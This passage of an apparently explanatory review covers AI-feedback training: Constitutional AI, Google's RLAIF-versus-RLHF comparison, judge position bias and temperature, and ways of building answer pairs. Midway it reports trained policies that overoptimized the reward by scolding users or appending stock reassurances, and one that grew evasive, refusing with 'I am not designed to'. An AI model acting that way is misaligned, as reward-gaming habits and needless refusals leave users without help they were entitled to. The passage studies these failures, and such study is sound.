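Here c stands for one possible chain. Suppose seven in ten chains favor A, and the judge gives the letter each chain favors a probability of 0.98. The average probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69, but any single chain gives either 0.98 or 0.02. When Bai and colleagues tested the judge on the 438 pairs, averaging over five chains made it slightly more accurate still, but they didn't average over chains for the training labels.

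Noise from single chains can't be the whole explanation. Over many similar pairs, labels of 0.98 and 0.02 would still average about 0.69, and the preference model would learn that average unless it memorized individual labels. The judge may also have been overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, because such training concentrates probability on whatever earned the most reward. Dividing the models' scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three sets of questions. The same correction would change a two-way label of 0.98 to 0.83.

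Bai and colleagues chose a blunter remedy called clamping, which moves any label outside a set range to the nearest end. They first tried a range of 20% to 80%, then 40% to 60%.

| Judge's label for A | Score gap it asks for | After clamping to 20–80% | After clamping to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

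The narrower range cuts the largest gap from 3.9 to 0.4. The effect in reinforcement learning is much larger than the change in the gap itself, because the best policy multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δr/β). At β = 1, the unclamped gap multiplies the odds by 49 and the clamped gap by 1.5. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 8 × 10^16 and 58. This fits the researchers' observation that policies trained without clamping learned to give more extreme responses. The wider range improved results slightly and the narrower one improved them further, so they used 40% to 60% for the main runs with a reasoning judge. These findings are again qualitative.

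Clamping preserves some differences in confidence. If all the chains of reasoning favor A, the average clamped label is 0.60. If seven in ten do, it is 0.54, which corresponds to a gap of 0.16 between the two responses' scores. Clear cases still produce larger gaps than contested ones, but on a compressed scale. The problem is still relevant because, as Lambert notes, judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before they choose.

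### One preference model for two kinds of labels

Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a single preference model on all of them, which they call a hybrid. About 57% of its training data therefore came from the AI judge.

The preference model gives a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the scale of each kind of label affects how it trades them off. The human helpfulness labels were hard labels, which put no upper limit on the gap between two responses' scores, whereas a clamped AI label sets a target gap of at most 0.41. Clamping might therefore make harmlessness count for less when the two goals conflict. Bai and colleagues don't discuss this, and the policy trained on clamped labels was actually slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on ordinary soft labels.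 Kundu and colleagues adjusted for the difference in scale in one of their models by converting the AI labels to hard labels before mixing them with human ones.

Reinforcement learning then started from the revised model, which had also written the pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected that using one model for both would work better because, at least early in training, the policy's answers would resemble those the preference model had trained on. They didn't test an alternative. Kundu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that a close match isn't essential. In two of their runs, a 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote all the AI-judged pairs, and the resulting preference models still trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with some success.

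About three quarters of the prompts in the runs also had no comparisons in the preference model's training data. These were 965,442 prompts generated by language models, added to the 318,127 from the supervised stage. The preference model also stayed fixed while the policy changed. Bai and colleagues had found it valuable to update the preference model weekly with human labels, and they name doing the same with AI labels, which would need no human work, as a next step.

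### What the crowdworkers found

To test the finished models, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models answered each message, and chose the answer they preferred. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at various sizes and stages of training. They converted the choices into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means that crowdworkers prefer a model's answer about 64% of the time.

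The models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than the revised model they started from, and more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. They lost little helpfulness. These are the paper's best-supported claims, because people who had no part in the training judged the models. The gain over the revised model is also the clearest evidence that the AI comparisons were useful, since the two models differ only in the reinforcement learning stage.

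A different measurement gave a similar result. The researchers trained a language model to predict how harmful crowdworkers would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. Predicted harm fell steadily during training with AI feedback. It also fell for the model trained on human harmlessness labels, but rose for the model trained only to be helpful. The researchers warn that such ratings may be poorly calibrated, because people use the scale differently.

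They also describe the new models as "virtually never evasive", but support this with sample answers rather than a count. The samples do show a clear contrast. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the model trained on human labels replied only that it wouldn't respond, while the new model objected to the wording and then discussed affordable housing and support services.

### Harshness and stock phrases

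Policies trained for too long scolded users or added the same comforting words, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers on harmful topics. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such policy gave a sound answer rejecting the idea, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues identify this as the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured two months earlier. They show examples but don't report how often the phrases occurred or when in training they began.

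Milder forms appear in the main model too. The appendix prints 16 answers from the version with a reasoning judge, and four contain "I'm here to support you". The phrase suits the two answers to questions about an abusive husband or teacher, but it also appears in answers to a question about shoplifting and one asking whether Asians can be trusted. The answer to the latter also suggests therapy.

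Several principles favour a friendly, cordial or pleasant manner, so the judge may have slightly preferred answers that ended with a kind phrase. Reinforcement learning could then have turned that small preference into a habit, as with the numbered lists earlier. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, as the researchers didn't trace the phrases back to the labels.

To address this, the researchers rewrote some of the principles. Three of the 16 include a warning to the judge against answers that sound preachy, overly reactive, accusatory or condescending. The change seemed to improve behavior, again judged qualitatively. Each label used a randomly drawn principle, so only about one in five came from a principle with such a warning.

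Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model on 97,706 AI comparisons and no human labels, using principles that asked which answer was better for humanity and showed less self-interest from the AI. After about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy became evasive and often began its answers with stock phrases such as "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". Before training, it picked immortality when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, but at 250 steps it said that such questions were best left to humans. Crowdworkers rated it less and less helpful as training went on.

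A policy trained with the same AI comparisons plus an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons avoided the evasiveness. The human half of the data therefore seems important, and the success of the 2022 models isn't evidence that AI comparisons alone would have been enough. The change from "you are valued" to "I am not designed to" suggests that the stock phrases depend on what the principles reward, although the two projects also differed in other ways, including model size and prompts.

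### The comparison with human labels

The main result is that AI feedback produced a more harmless model than human feedback. This result compares two complete training procedures, which differed in more than their labels.

| | Model trained on human harmlessness labels | Model trained on AI harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Crowdworkers | Language model |
| Criterion | Harmlessness, with evasive answers often rewarded | 16 principles, three with warnings against preachy or reactive answers |
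| Pairs compared | Collected in the earlier project | Written by the revised model |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Revised model |

The change in criterion probably matters most. In the final tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The crowdworkers whose labels had trained the older preference model had received no such instruction. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suspect it explains why the harmlessness score of the model trained with those labels declined late in training, as the model became more evasive. They had also hired workers for the labels and the tests through different platforms.

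Because of these differences, the result doesn't show whether an AI judge labels a given pair better or worse than a person would. Labels from crowdworkers with the new instructions might have produced an equally good preference model, and the revised starting model might have helped the human-labeled version just as much. The procedure as a whole still produced a better assistant by the standard its developers cared about, and part of its appeal was that they could change that standard without relabeling by hand.

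Kundu and colleagues came somewhat closer to isolating the effect of the labels by testing preference models directly, without reinforcement learning. On 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers agreed on the more harmless answer, a preference model trained only on AI labels beat one of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two models had also learned from different prompts and answers. To isolate the effect of the labels, people and an AI judge would have to label the same pairs under the same instructions, and the two models would have to be trained identically.

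## AI labels tested against human labels, and the effect of answer order (2023 to 2024)

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) ran much of the experiment that Constitutional AI had lacked. They took response pairs that people had already judged, had a language model judge them again, and trained one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They released the first version in September 2023, nine months after Constitutional AI, and published the final one in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

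### The same pairs, judged twice

The experiment covered summarization, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. It used Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project for the first task, and more than 40,000 human comparisons published by Bai, Jones and colleagues for each of the other two. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not trained with reinforcement learning. The policies and preference models started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version in the study.

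For each pair of summaries, Lee and colleagues gave the judge a prompt that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like instructions for human labelers, and had it explain which summary was better. They then appended "Preferred Summary=" and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, which gave a soft label as in Constitutional AI. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results. At GPT-4's prices at the time, they estimated that each pair cost $0.06 to label, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

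Little else differed between the two versions. Both used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, with the same KL penalty. For summarization, the two preference models started from different checkpoints because each kind of label worked better with a different one, but the choice of checkpoint changed their accuracy by only about a percentage point. Human raters then compared the finished policies with each other and with the starting model.

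| | Starting model | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | – | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | – | 59% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: preferred to the starting model | – | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 64% | 91% | 78% |

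In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. The correction removed more than half of the policies' advantage over the starting model. This may be too much, since a longer summary can be better because it contains more. The correction hardly affects the comparison between AI and human labels, because the two policies wrote summaries of similar length.

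The finding that the two methods were equally preferred also has a margin of error. All the human evaluations together used about 2,000 items, each judged by three raters. With 500 items, for example, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a real difference of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction, so the finding of equal quality comes from tasks on which both methods worked.

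The difference in harmlessness is too large to be chance, and Lee and colleagues don't explain it. Raters judged only whether each answer was harmless, so a policy could have scored 100% by refusing every request. The result shows that AI labels made the policy safer by this measure, but not whether it remained useful on the same prompts.

### Less accurate preference models, equally good policies

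The preference models trained on AI labels agreed with people less often than those trained on human labels. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, their accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.3%. The gap was wider on helpfulness, at 67.8% compared with 76.0%, yet people liked the resulting policies equally. On harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels was 2.4 points less accurate but produced the more harmless policy.

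Part of the explanation is that the test favored the human-trained models. As Lee and colleagues point out, the training labels for these models came from the same source as the test labels, so the models could also learn the raters' habits. Suppose that 30% of the pairs are near ties, which raters usually settle by choosing the summary that ends with a question. A preference model that orders every other pair correctly and guesses on the near ties scores 85%. If it learns the raters' habit and agrees with them on 80% of the near ties, it scores 94% without being any better at recognizing a good summary. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also treats human preferences as the standard, defining any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and people's as bias in the AI.

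Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. The test pairs came from older models, not from the policies later trained using the preference models.

Two other experiments by Lee and colleagues show that a preference model's accuracy can be an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. In one, they compared labels from a short prompt with labels from the detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt's labels matched human labels slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the preference model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). People still preferred the policy trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction.

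In the other experiment, PaLM 2 Extra-Small labeled the summaries itself. Its labels agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet the resulting policy beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, or 59% after the length correction, the same as with the large judge. The loss of fifteen points in label agreement made almost no difference here, even though a gain of two points made a visible difference in the first experiment. Low accuracy can be a sign of a badly broken preference model, but Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test is to train a policy and ask people to evaluate it.

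### When the order decides the verdict

The order of two answers can by itself change which one an AI judge chooses. Lee and colleagues measured this effect by having models judge each pair of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of cases, compared with 21% for PaLM 2 Small and 56% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small. In those cases, the large model chose the first position 94% of the time, whereas Small and Extra-Small chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

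A simple model helps to explain these numbers. Let g be the quality gap between answers A and B as the judge perceives it, and let b be a bonus for the first position, both in log-odds. Then

P(A wins when shown first) = σ(g + b)

P(A wins when shown second) = σ(g − b)

Position decides the verdict whenever the position bonus b is larger in absolute value than the quality gap g. The same judge will therefore look much more biased on close pairs than on easy ones, which agrees with the earlier research reviewed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Two samples from the same policy are often close in quality, so position bias may affect on-policy pairs more than the mixed pairs in many benchmarks. A weak judge with a modest position bonus can also change its verdict often when the order is swapped, because it barely detects the quality gap. *DIAL* (2026)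 adds the order effect to the Bradley-Terry model as a separate term, so that a strong position bonus can be distinguished from low sensitivity to quality.

### What swapping the answers repairs

Suppose answer A's score is 0.5 higher than answer B's, and the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever answer comes first. The judge gives A a probability of σ(1.5), or 0.82, when A comes first and σ(−0.5), or 0.38, when it comes second. The average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 that an unbiased judge would give. In this model, the average is always above 0.5 for the better answer, however large the bonus for coming first.

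Averaging the two labels shrinks the gap between the answers. A label of 0.60 trains the preference model toward a gap of about 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a bonus of 3, the two labels would be 0.97 and 0.08, and their average of 0.52 would correspond to a gap of only 0.09. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the gap of 0.5 exactly, provided the bonus is the same in both orders. Hard labels would lose the preference entirely in this example, because A and B each win once.

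Randomizing the order requires only one judgment per pair instead of two. The preference model scores each answer separately, without information about where the answer appeared in the judge's prompt. If half of many similar pairs get the label 0.82 and half get 0.38, its best prediction is 0.60. Random order therefore leads to the same target as swapping, but with noisier labels.

Position bias becomes dangerous when the order of the answers depends on their source. Suppose a developer always shows the newer model's answer first. If the judge gives the first answer a bonus of 1, it labels that answer 0.73 even when both are equally good. The preference model isn't given the position, so it learns to add a point for whatever distinguishes the newer model's writing, such as a friendly opening or a certain layout. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.5 would then multiply the odds of such answers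 by 7.4.

A response's position is sometimes confounded with its source. The human annotators behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper offers two explanations, that people prefer what they read last and that stronger models may have written the second response more often. A similar problem affects the main experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of AI judges for model rankings. The experiment always placed a reference answer first and the candidate second, and the paper acknowledges that any position preference would not average out.

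### Position bias in later judges

Judges have improved since PaLM 2, but unevenly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with expert human judgments. It showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The same measure can be calculated from Lee and colleagues' results for PaLM 2 Large, which chose the first position in both orders for about 17% of pairs and the second in both orders for about 1%. Its other verdicts were split evenly between positions, so the first position won 58% of the time overall, a difference of 0.08.

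| Judge | Pairs | Departure from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Reddit summaries | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 8B | MT-Bench | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 0.13 |
| PaLM 2 Small | Reddit summaries | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | MT-Bench | 0.08 |
| PaLM 2 Large | Reddit summaries | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MT-Bench | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MT-Bench | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 0.002 |

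The two datasets contain different pairs, so the comparison between them is rough. Within MT-Bench, small and cheap judges tended to be the most biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still noticeably favored one position. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost the same verdicts as before, with a reliability above 0.95. They also repeated their position bias, so a judge's consistency with itself is weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

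A judge can show almost no average lean toward either position and still be unreliable, because flips toward the first position can cancel flips toward the second. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found only a moderate average lean toward the first answer, but only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. Some small models do worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answer order in 1,120 pairs led to inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

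The same judge can favor different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it stuck to the second position 273 times and to the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 stuck to the second position 794 times and to the first once in that study, but departed from an even split by only 0.04 on MT-Bench. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's position bias with the prompt and kind of answers they will actually use, because they can't correct for it by subtracting a published figure.

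Answer order also affects specialized judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the answers in one order and 29.6 with the order changed. The researchers randomized the order while collecting rewards for their own training. *J4R* (2025) instead trains the judge to treat both orders of a pair as equivalent, and reports that this improved both accuracy and consistency. Randomizing is probably enough where the effect is small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of being ranked first varied from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if there were no bias. The researchers also randomized the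 order for every judgment.

### The judge's own temperature

Sampling temperature affects the judge as well as the policy whenever the judge writes out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues normally ran the judge at T = 0. When they sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting labels, the judge's agreement with people fell.

| Explanations | Temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
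| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Random variation between samples can't explain this, because averaging 4 explanations gave nearly the same results as averaging 16. Lee and colleagues suspect that the explanations got worse at higher temperatures. In one example, only one of two summaries of a post about sick kittens named the parasite involved. At a temperature of 1, the judge mistakenly credited this detail to the other summary and chose that one.

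Later work often finds the opposite. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had judges grade single answers from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o, the correlation with human grades was 0.666 for the average of five sampled grades and 0.635 for a single grade from greedy decoding (the equivalent of T = 0). For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were 0.641 and 0.593. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1's judgments about summaries were 61.4% accurate by majority of three sampled runs, 59.1% accurate in a single sampled run and 58.4% accurate without sampling.

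The difference may lie in what the judge outputs at T = 0. Yamauchi and colleagues' judge had to give a whole number, while an average of several scores can fall between 4 and 5 when the judge is undecided. Lee and colleagues' label was already a probability, so averaging had less to add. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) supports this reading. It found that weighting each possible verdict by its probability, without repeated sampling, beat taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. The models also differ by a generation or more, and a newer judge may reason as well at T = 1 as at T = 0. The effect varied even among early judges, as Bai and colleagues saw a slight gain from averaging five chains of reasoning.

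Relying on a single sampled verdict is the riskiest choice. When Yagubyan's study repeated the same comparison at a temperature of 1, a verdict disagreed with the majority 13.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 repetitions for the majority to match the result of 50 with 95% probability. The study was a stress test with 29 pairs of similarly good answers, and it randomized answer order between repetitions, so some of the variation may reflect position bias. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

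This noise matters less when the verdicts train a preference model, which averages over many pairs, than when they are used directly in the reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used a judge's comparisons to reward a policy for creative writing, and taking two votes instead of one produced a better policy. But temperature is rarely the most important setting. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of judge mattered more than any other design decision, and recommends averaging over two or three different models.

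### Scoring one answer at a time

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the preference model. In this variant, which they call direct RLAIF, the judge reads a single answer during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. The program takes the probability of each rating and computes the average:

s(y|x) = Σ_i i · P(i|y,x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 5, the score is the weighted average, 6.9. The program rescales this to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

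On summaries, with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, people preferred the directly trained policy to the starting model 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy trained through a preference model with the same judge. When people compared the two trained policies, they preferred the directly trained one 60% of the time. After the length correction, these figures were 65%, 59% and 56%. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct training did better because the judge's preferences don't pass through a second model, which may copy them imperfectly, and because the judge doesn't become outdated as the policy's answers change.

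Position bias may be a third reason for direct scoring's advantage. When the two answers were swapped, the small judge still chose the same position 56% of the time, so its averaged labels must have contained little information about many pairs. Rating one answer at a time avoids this problem. Direct scoring might therefore have a smaller advantage with a judge that compares answers well, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

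*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and comparisons from ten judges on the same three tasks. Wherever it had results for both, the ratings agreed with people more often. On harmlessness, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people 79% of the time and its comparisons 56%. But the paper scored each order separately and averaged the two accuracies, whereas Lee and colleagues averaged the labels first. In the earlier example with labels of 0.82 and 0.38, averaging the accuracies counts the judge as half right, while averaging the labels gives 0.60, which counts as right. The results show that ratings beat comparisons in a random order, but not that they beat comparisons averaged over both orders.

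*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagreed in 60% of cases, for both human and AI judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that judges rating a single answer are still sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria.

### Imitating the judge instead

In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, a small policy learned from the preferences of a much larger model, but it might have learned as much by imitating the larger model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, February 2024) tested this alternative.

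Many open models of the time first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on comparisons judged by the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this method with several base models, using 10% of their prompts for imitation and the rest for AI feedback, with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Feedback from GPT-4 usually raised the win rate on a standard test by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the imitation stage, its feedback added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude.

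Their explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it sees. They illustrate this by simulating 100 possible answers, with a weak model's answers typically ranking around the 40th percentile and a strong model's around the 80th. Comparing 500,000 pairs from the weak model and then optimizing at β = 0.1 improved it, but not to the level of a model that imitated the strong one, because the pairs contained too few good answers to reinforce. The base model also affected the results. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing a Llama model's, while the Llama model stayed below 48% with either.

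GPT-4 both labeled the training pairs and judged the final test, which should have favored AI feedback. But this may also have favored imitation, since GPT-4 might be biased toward answers that resemble its own. Without human raters, the experiment can't separate these effects. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback of this kind. They expect human comparisons to remain useful, because people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one.

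In Lee and colleagues' direct scoring experiment on helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, so there was no stronger model to imitate. People still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, though this figure isn't corrected for length. AI feedback can therefore add something that imitation can't, which matters most to developers whose own model is already among the strongest. The small policy in their main experiments might still have done just as well by copying PaLM 2 Large's summaries, since they didn't test this.

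### Preferred, but less often satisfactory

In *HRLAIF*, a March 2024 study from the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to judge answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, including mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Like Lee and colleagues, they asked it to give its reasoning and averaged its judgments over both answer orders. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the new model's answers in comparisons, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

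Li and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Checked against human judgments on samples, the AI labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple choice, where guessing would have done as well. The judge tended to favor detailed, attractive answers whether or not they were correct. Swapping the order couldn't fix this, because the bias came from the answers' content rather than their position.

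Their remedy, hybrid labeling, first checks the final answers against known solutions. A correct answer beats a wrong one, two wrong answers count as a tie, and the judge compares the reasoning only when both answers are correct. This raised label accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. They also added 1,000 training pairs in which a harmless rewrite beat a harmful answer. The policy trained on the new data produced satisfactory answers 2.08 percentage points more often than the starting model.

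The effect on the policy is uncertain because the human test had only 240 prompts. If each prompt counted once, the fall of 4.58 points corresponds to 11 prompts and the gain of 2.08 points to 5. The label errors are much better established, since Li and colleagues checked 500 pairs for each main type of prompt. These errors also show a limit of the Google experiment, which evaluated summaries and conversation mainly by human preference. A policy can win more comparisons and still be wrong more often on questions with a right answer.

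## How the pairs are drawn, and what the draw can bias (2023 to 2026)

An AI judge can choose only between the answers it receives, so a preference model can learn only from the differences within those pairs. These differences can be too small to be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels for very similar answers become noisy and expensive.

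The draw can change the order of the scores while the judge's preferences stay the same. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the policy writes all three equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal. If it almost never writes C, nearly all the useful comparisons are between A and B, and A scores about 1.39 points higher than B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how the answers were sampled.

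Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how the sampling of pairs affects a single DPO training step. An answer becomes more likely if it wins more often than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. The change is proportional to that difference and to how often the answer appears in the data, so an answer that never appears is not changed directly. The same calculation applies to a preference model, which trains on the same loss. In a real network, training on one answer also shifts similar ones, as Kim and colleagues observed when they trained on a single pair.

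### Ways to make a pair

The simplest method, used in Constitutional AI, is to draw both answers from one policy and have the judge label them. A habit found in all of the policy's answers can't affect these labels, because both answers have it. But the two answers are often about equally good or equally bad. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) print two answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to a user who wants to make an offensive claim about someone. Both help the user, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better, a wider margin than it gave most pairs.

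In July 2023 Yang and colleagues proposed generating the two answers from opposing prompts instead. For each conversation, a program makes two copies that differ only in a short description of the assistant, for example "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. The model answers both, and the program labels the answer to the first copy as the winner without using a judge. For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions modeled on the principles in Constitutional AI and drew one pair at random each time.

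Other developers collect answers from several models. *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset released in October 2023, uses models of different sizes and families. Each prompt has four answers, which GPT-4 grades together for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Seeing all four helps it apply the same standard to each. Any two answers with different grades can form a pair. A preference model trained only on this dataset matched human preferences on an average of 66.8% of pairs across several benchmarks, more than six percentage points above earlier open models.

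A developer can also sample n answers from one policy, score them with a judge or preference model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *West-of-N* (2024) uses this method to improve an existing preference model, which picks the best and worst answers in a tournament and then trains on those pairs. The paper reports gains comparable to those from collecting more human labels.

Some methods label a pair by how its answers were produced. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ALMoST, a 2023 method in which a strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt and the strong model's answer always counts as the winner. In RMBoost itself, a model writes one answer and then a deliberately better or worse version of it. In one example, the answers summarize a Reddit post about a family who overpaid for a tow truck after their car broke down. The worse summary leaves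 out that they had already called a breakdown service.

### Cleaner labels or more natural answers

Yang and colleagues compared pairs generated from opposed prompts with ordinary AI-judged pairs, using the same LLaMA model to write the answers and to judge them. They checked the resulting preference models against 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

| Model and task | Accuracy with AI-judged pairs | Accuracy with opposed prompts |
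|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmlessness | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| 7B, helpfulness | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| 30B, harmlessness | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| 30B, helpfulness | 66.2% | 66.7% |

An accuracy of 35.6% is worse than guessing, so the small judge's errors on harmlessness must have been systematic. Opposed prompts removed that problem but left the preference model barely better than chance. Human raters still scored the policy trained with opposed prompts clearly higher for harmlessness, at 5.62 against 3.38 for the other, on a scale where a tie would be 4.5. When the 30-billion-parameter model supplied the data, the scores were much closer, at 4.71 and 4.29.

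In another experiment, the researchers kept the pairs from the opposed prompts but had the AI judge relabel them, which separates the effect of the answers from that of the labels. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. With the 30B model it did so in only 55%, and on story outlines it preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels 64% of the time. More distinct answers were therefore not enough to make the weak judge's labels reliable, and most of the benefit came from not using them. Judges have become much better since 2023, so this reason for using opposed prompts now matters less.

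Shen and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared pair methods more directly. They used PaLM 2 Large to generate the data for each method, trained four small preference models on it, and measured how often those models agreed with held-out labels. The average agreement across the four models was as follows.

| How the pairs were made | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
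| Two draws, labeled by an AI judge | 56.2% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| Best and worst of several answers | 58.4% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Opposed prompts | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.2% |
| One answer and a better or worse version | 60.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| The dataset's own pairs and labels | 65.4% | 87.4% | 74.3% |

Pairs of ordinary draws from one policy came last on every task. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. Such pairs are typical of what the preference model will later score, but the judge makes mistakes in labeling them. Opposed prompts lead to more accurate labels, but the answers are less typical. Shen and colleagues' own method is a compromise that keeps one natural answer and changes the other. It uses about 30% more tokens than opposed prompts.

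The UltraFeedback column probably exaggerates the differences. The researchers built that test from the best and worst of four graded answers, keeping a pair only if the grades were at least 1.5 points apart. This means preference models trained on widely separated pairs were tested on the same kind of pair. On the Reddit summaries test, which has no such filter, best-against-worst selection gained only one point over ordinary draws.

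The table also contradicts West-of-N, which reported larger gains from its own method than from opposed prompts. That paper tested opposed prompts on the dataset Yang and colleagues had published, whereas Shen and colleagues used one strong model for every method. The quality of the model that writes the answers may matter as much as how they are paired.

### How temperature changes the pairs

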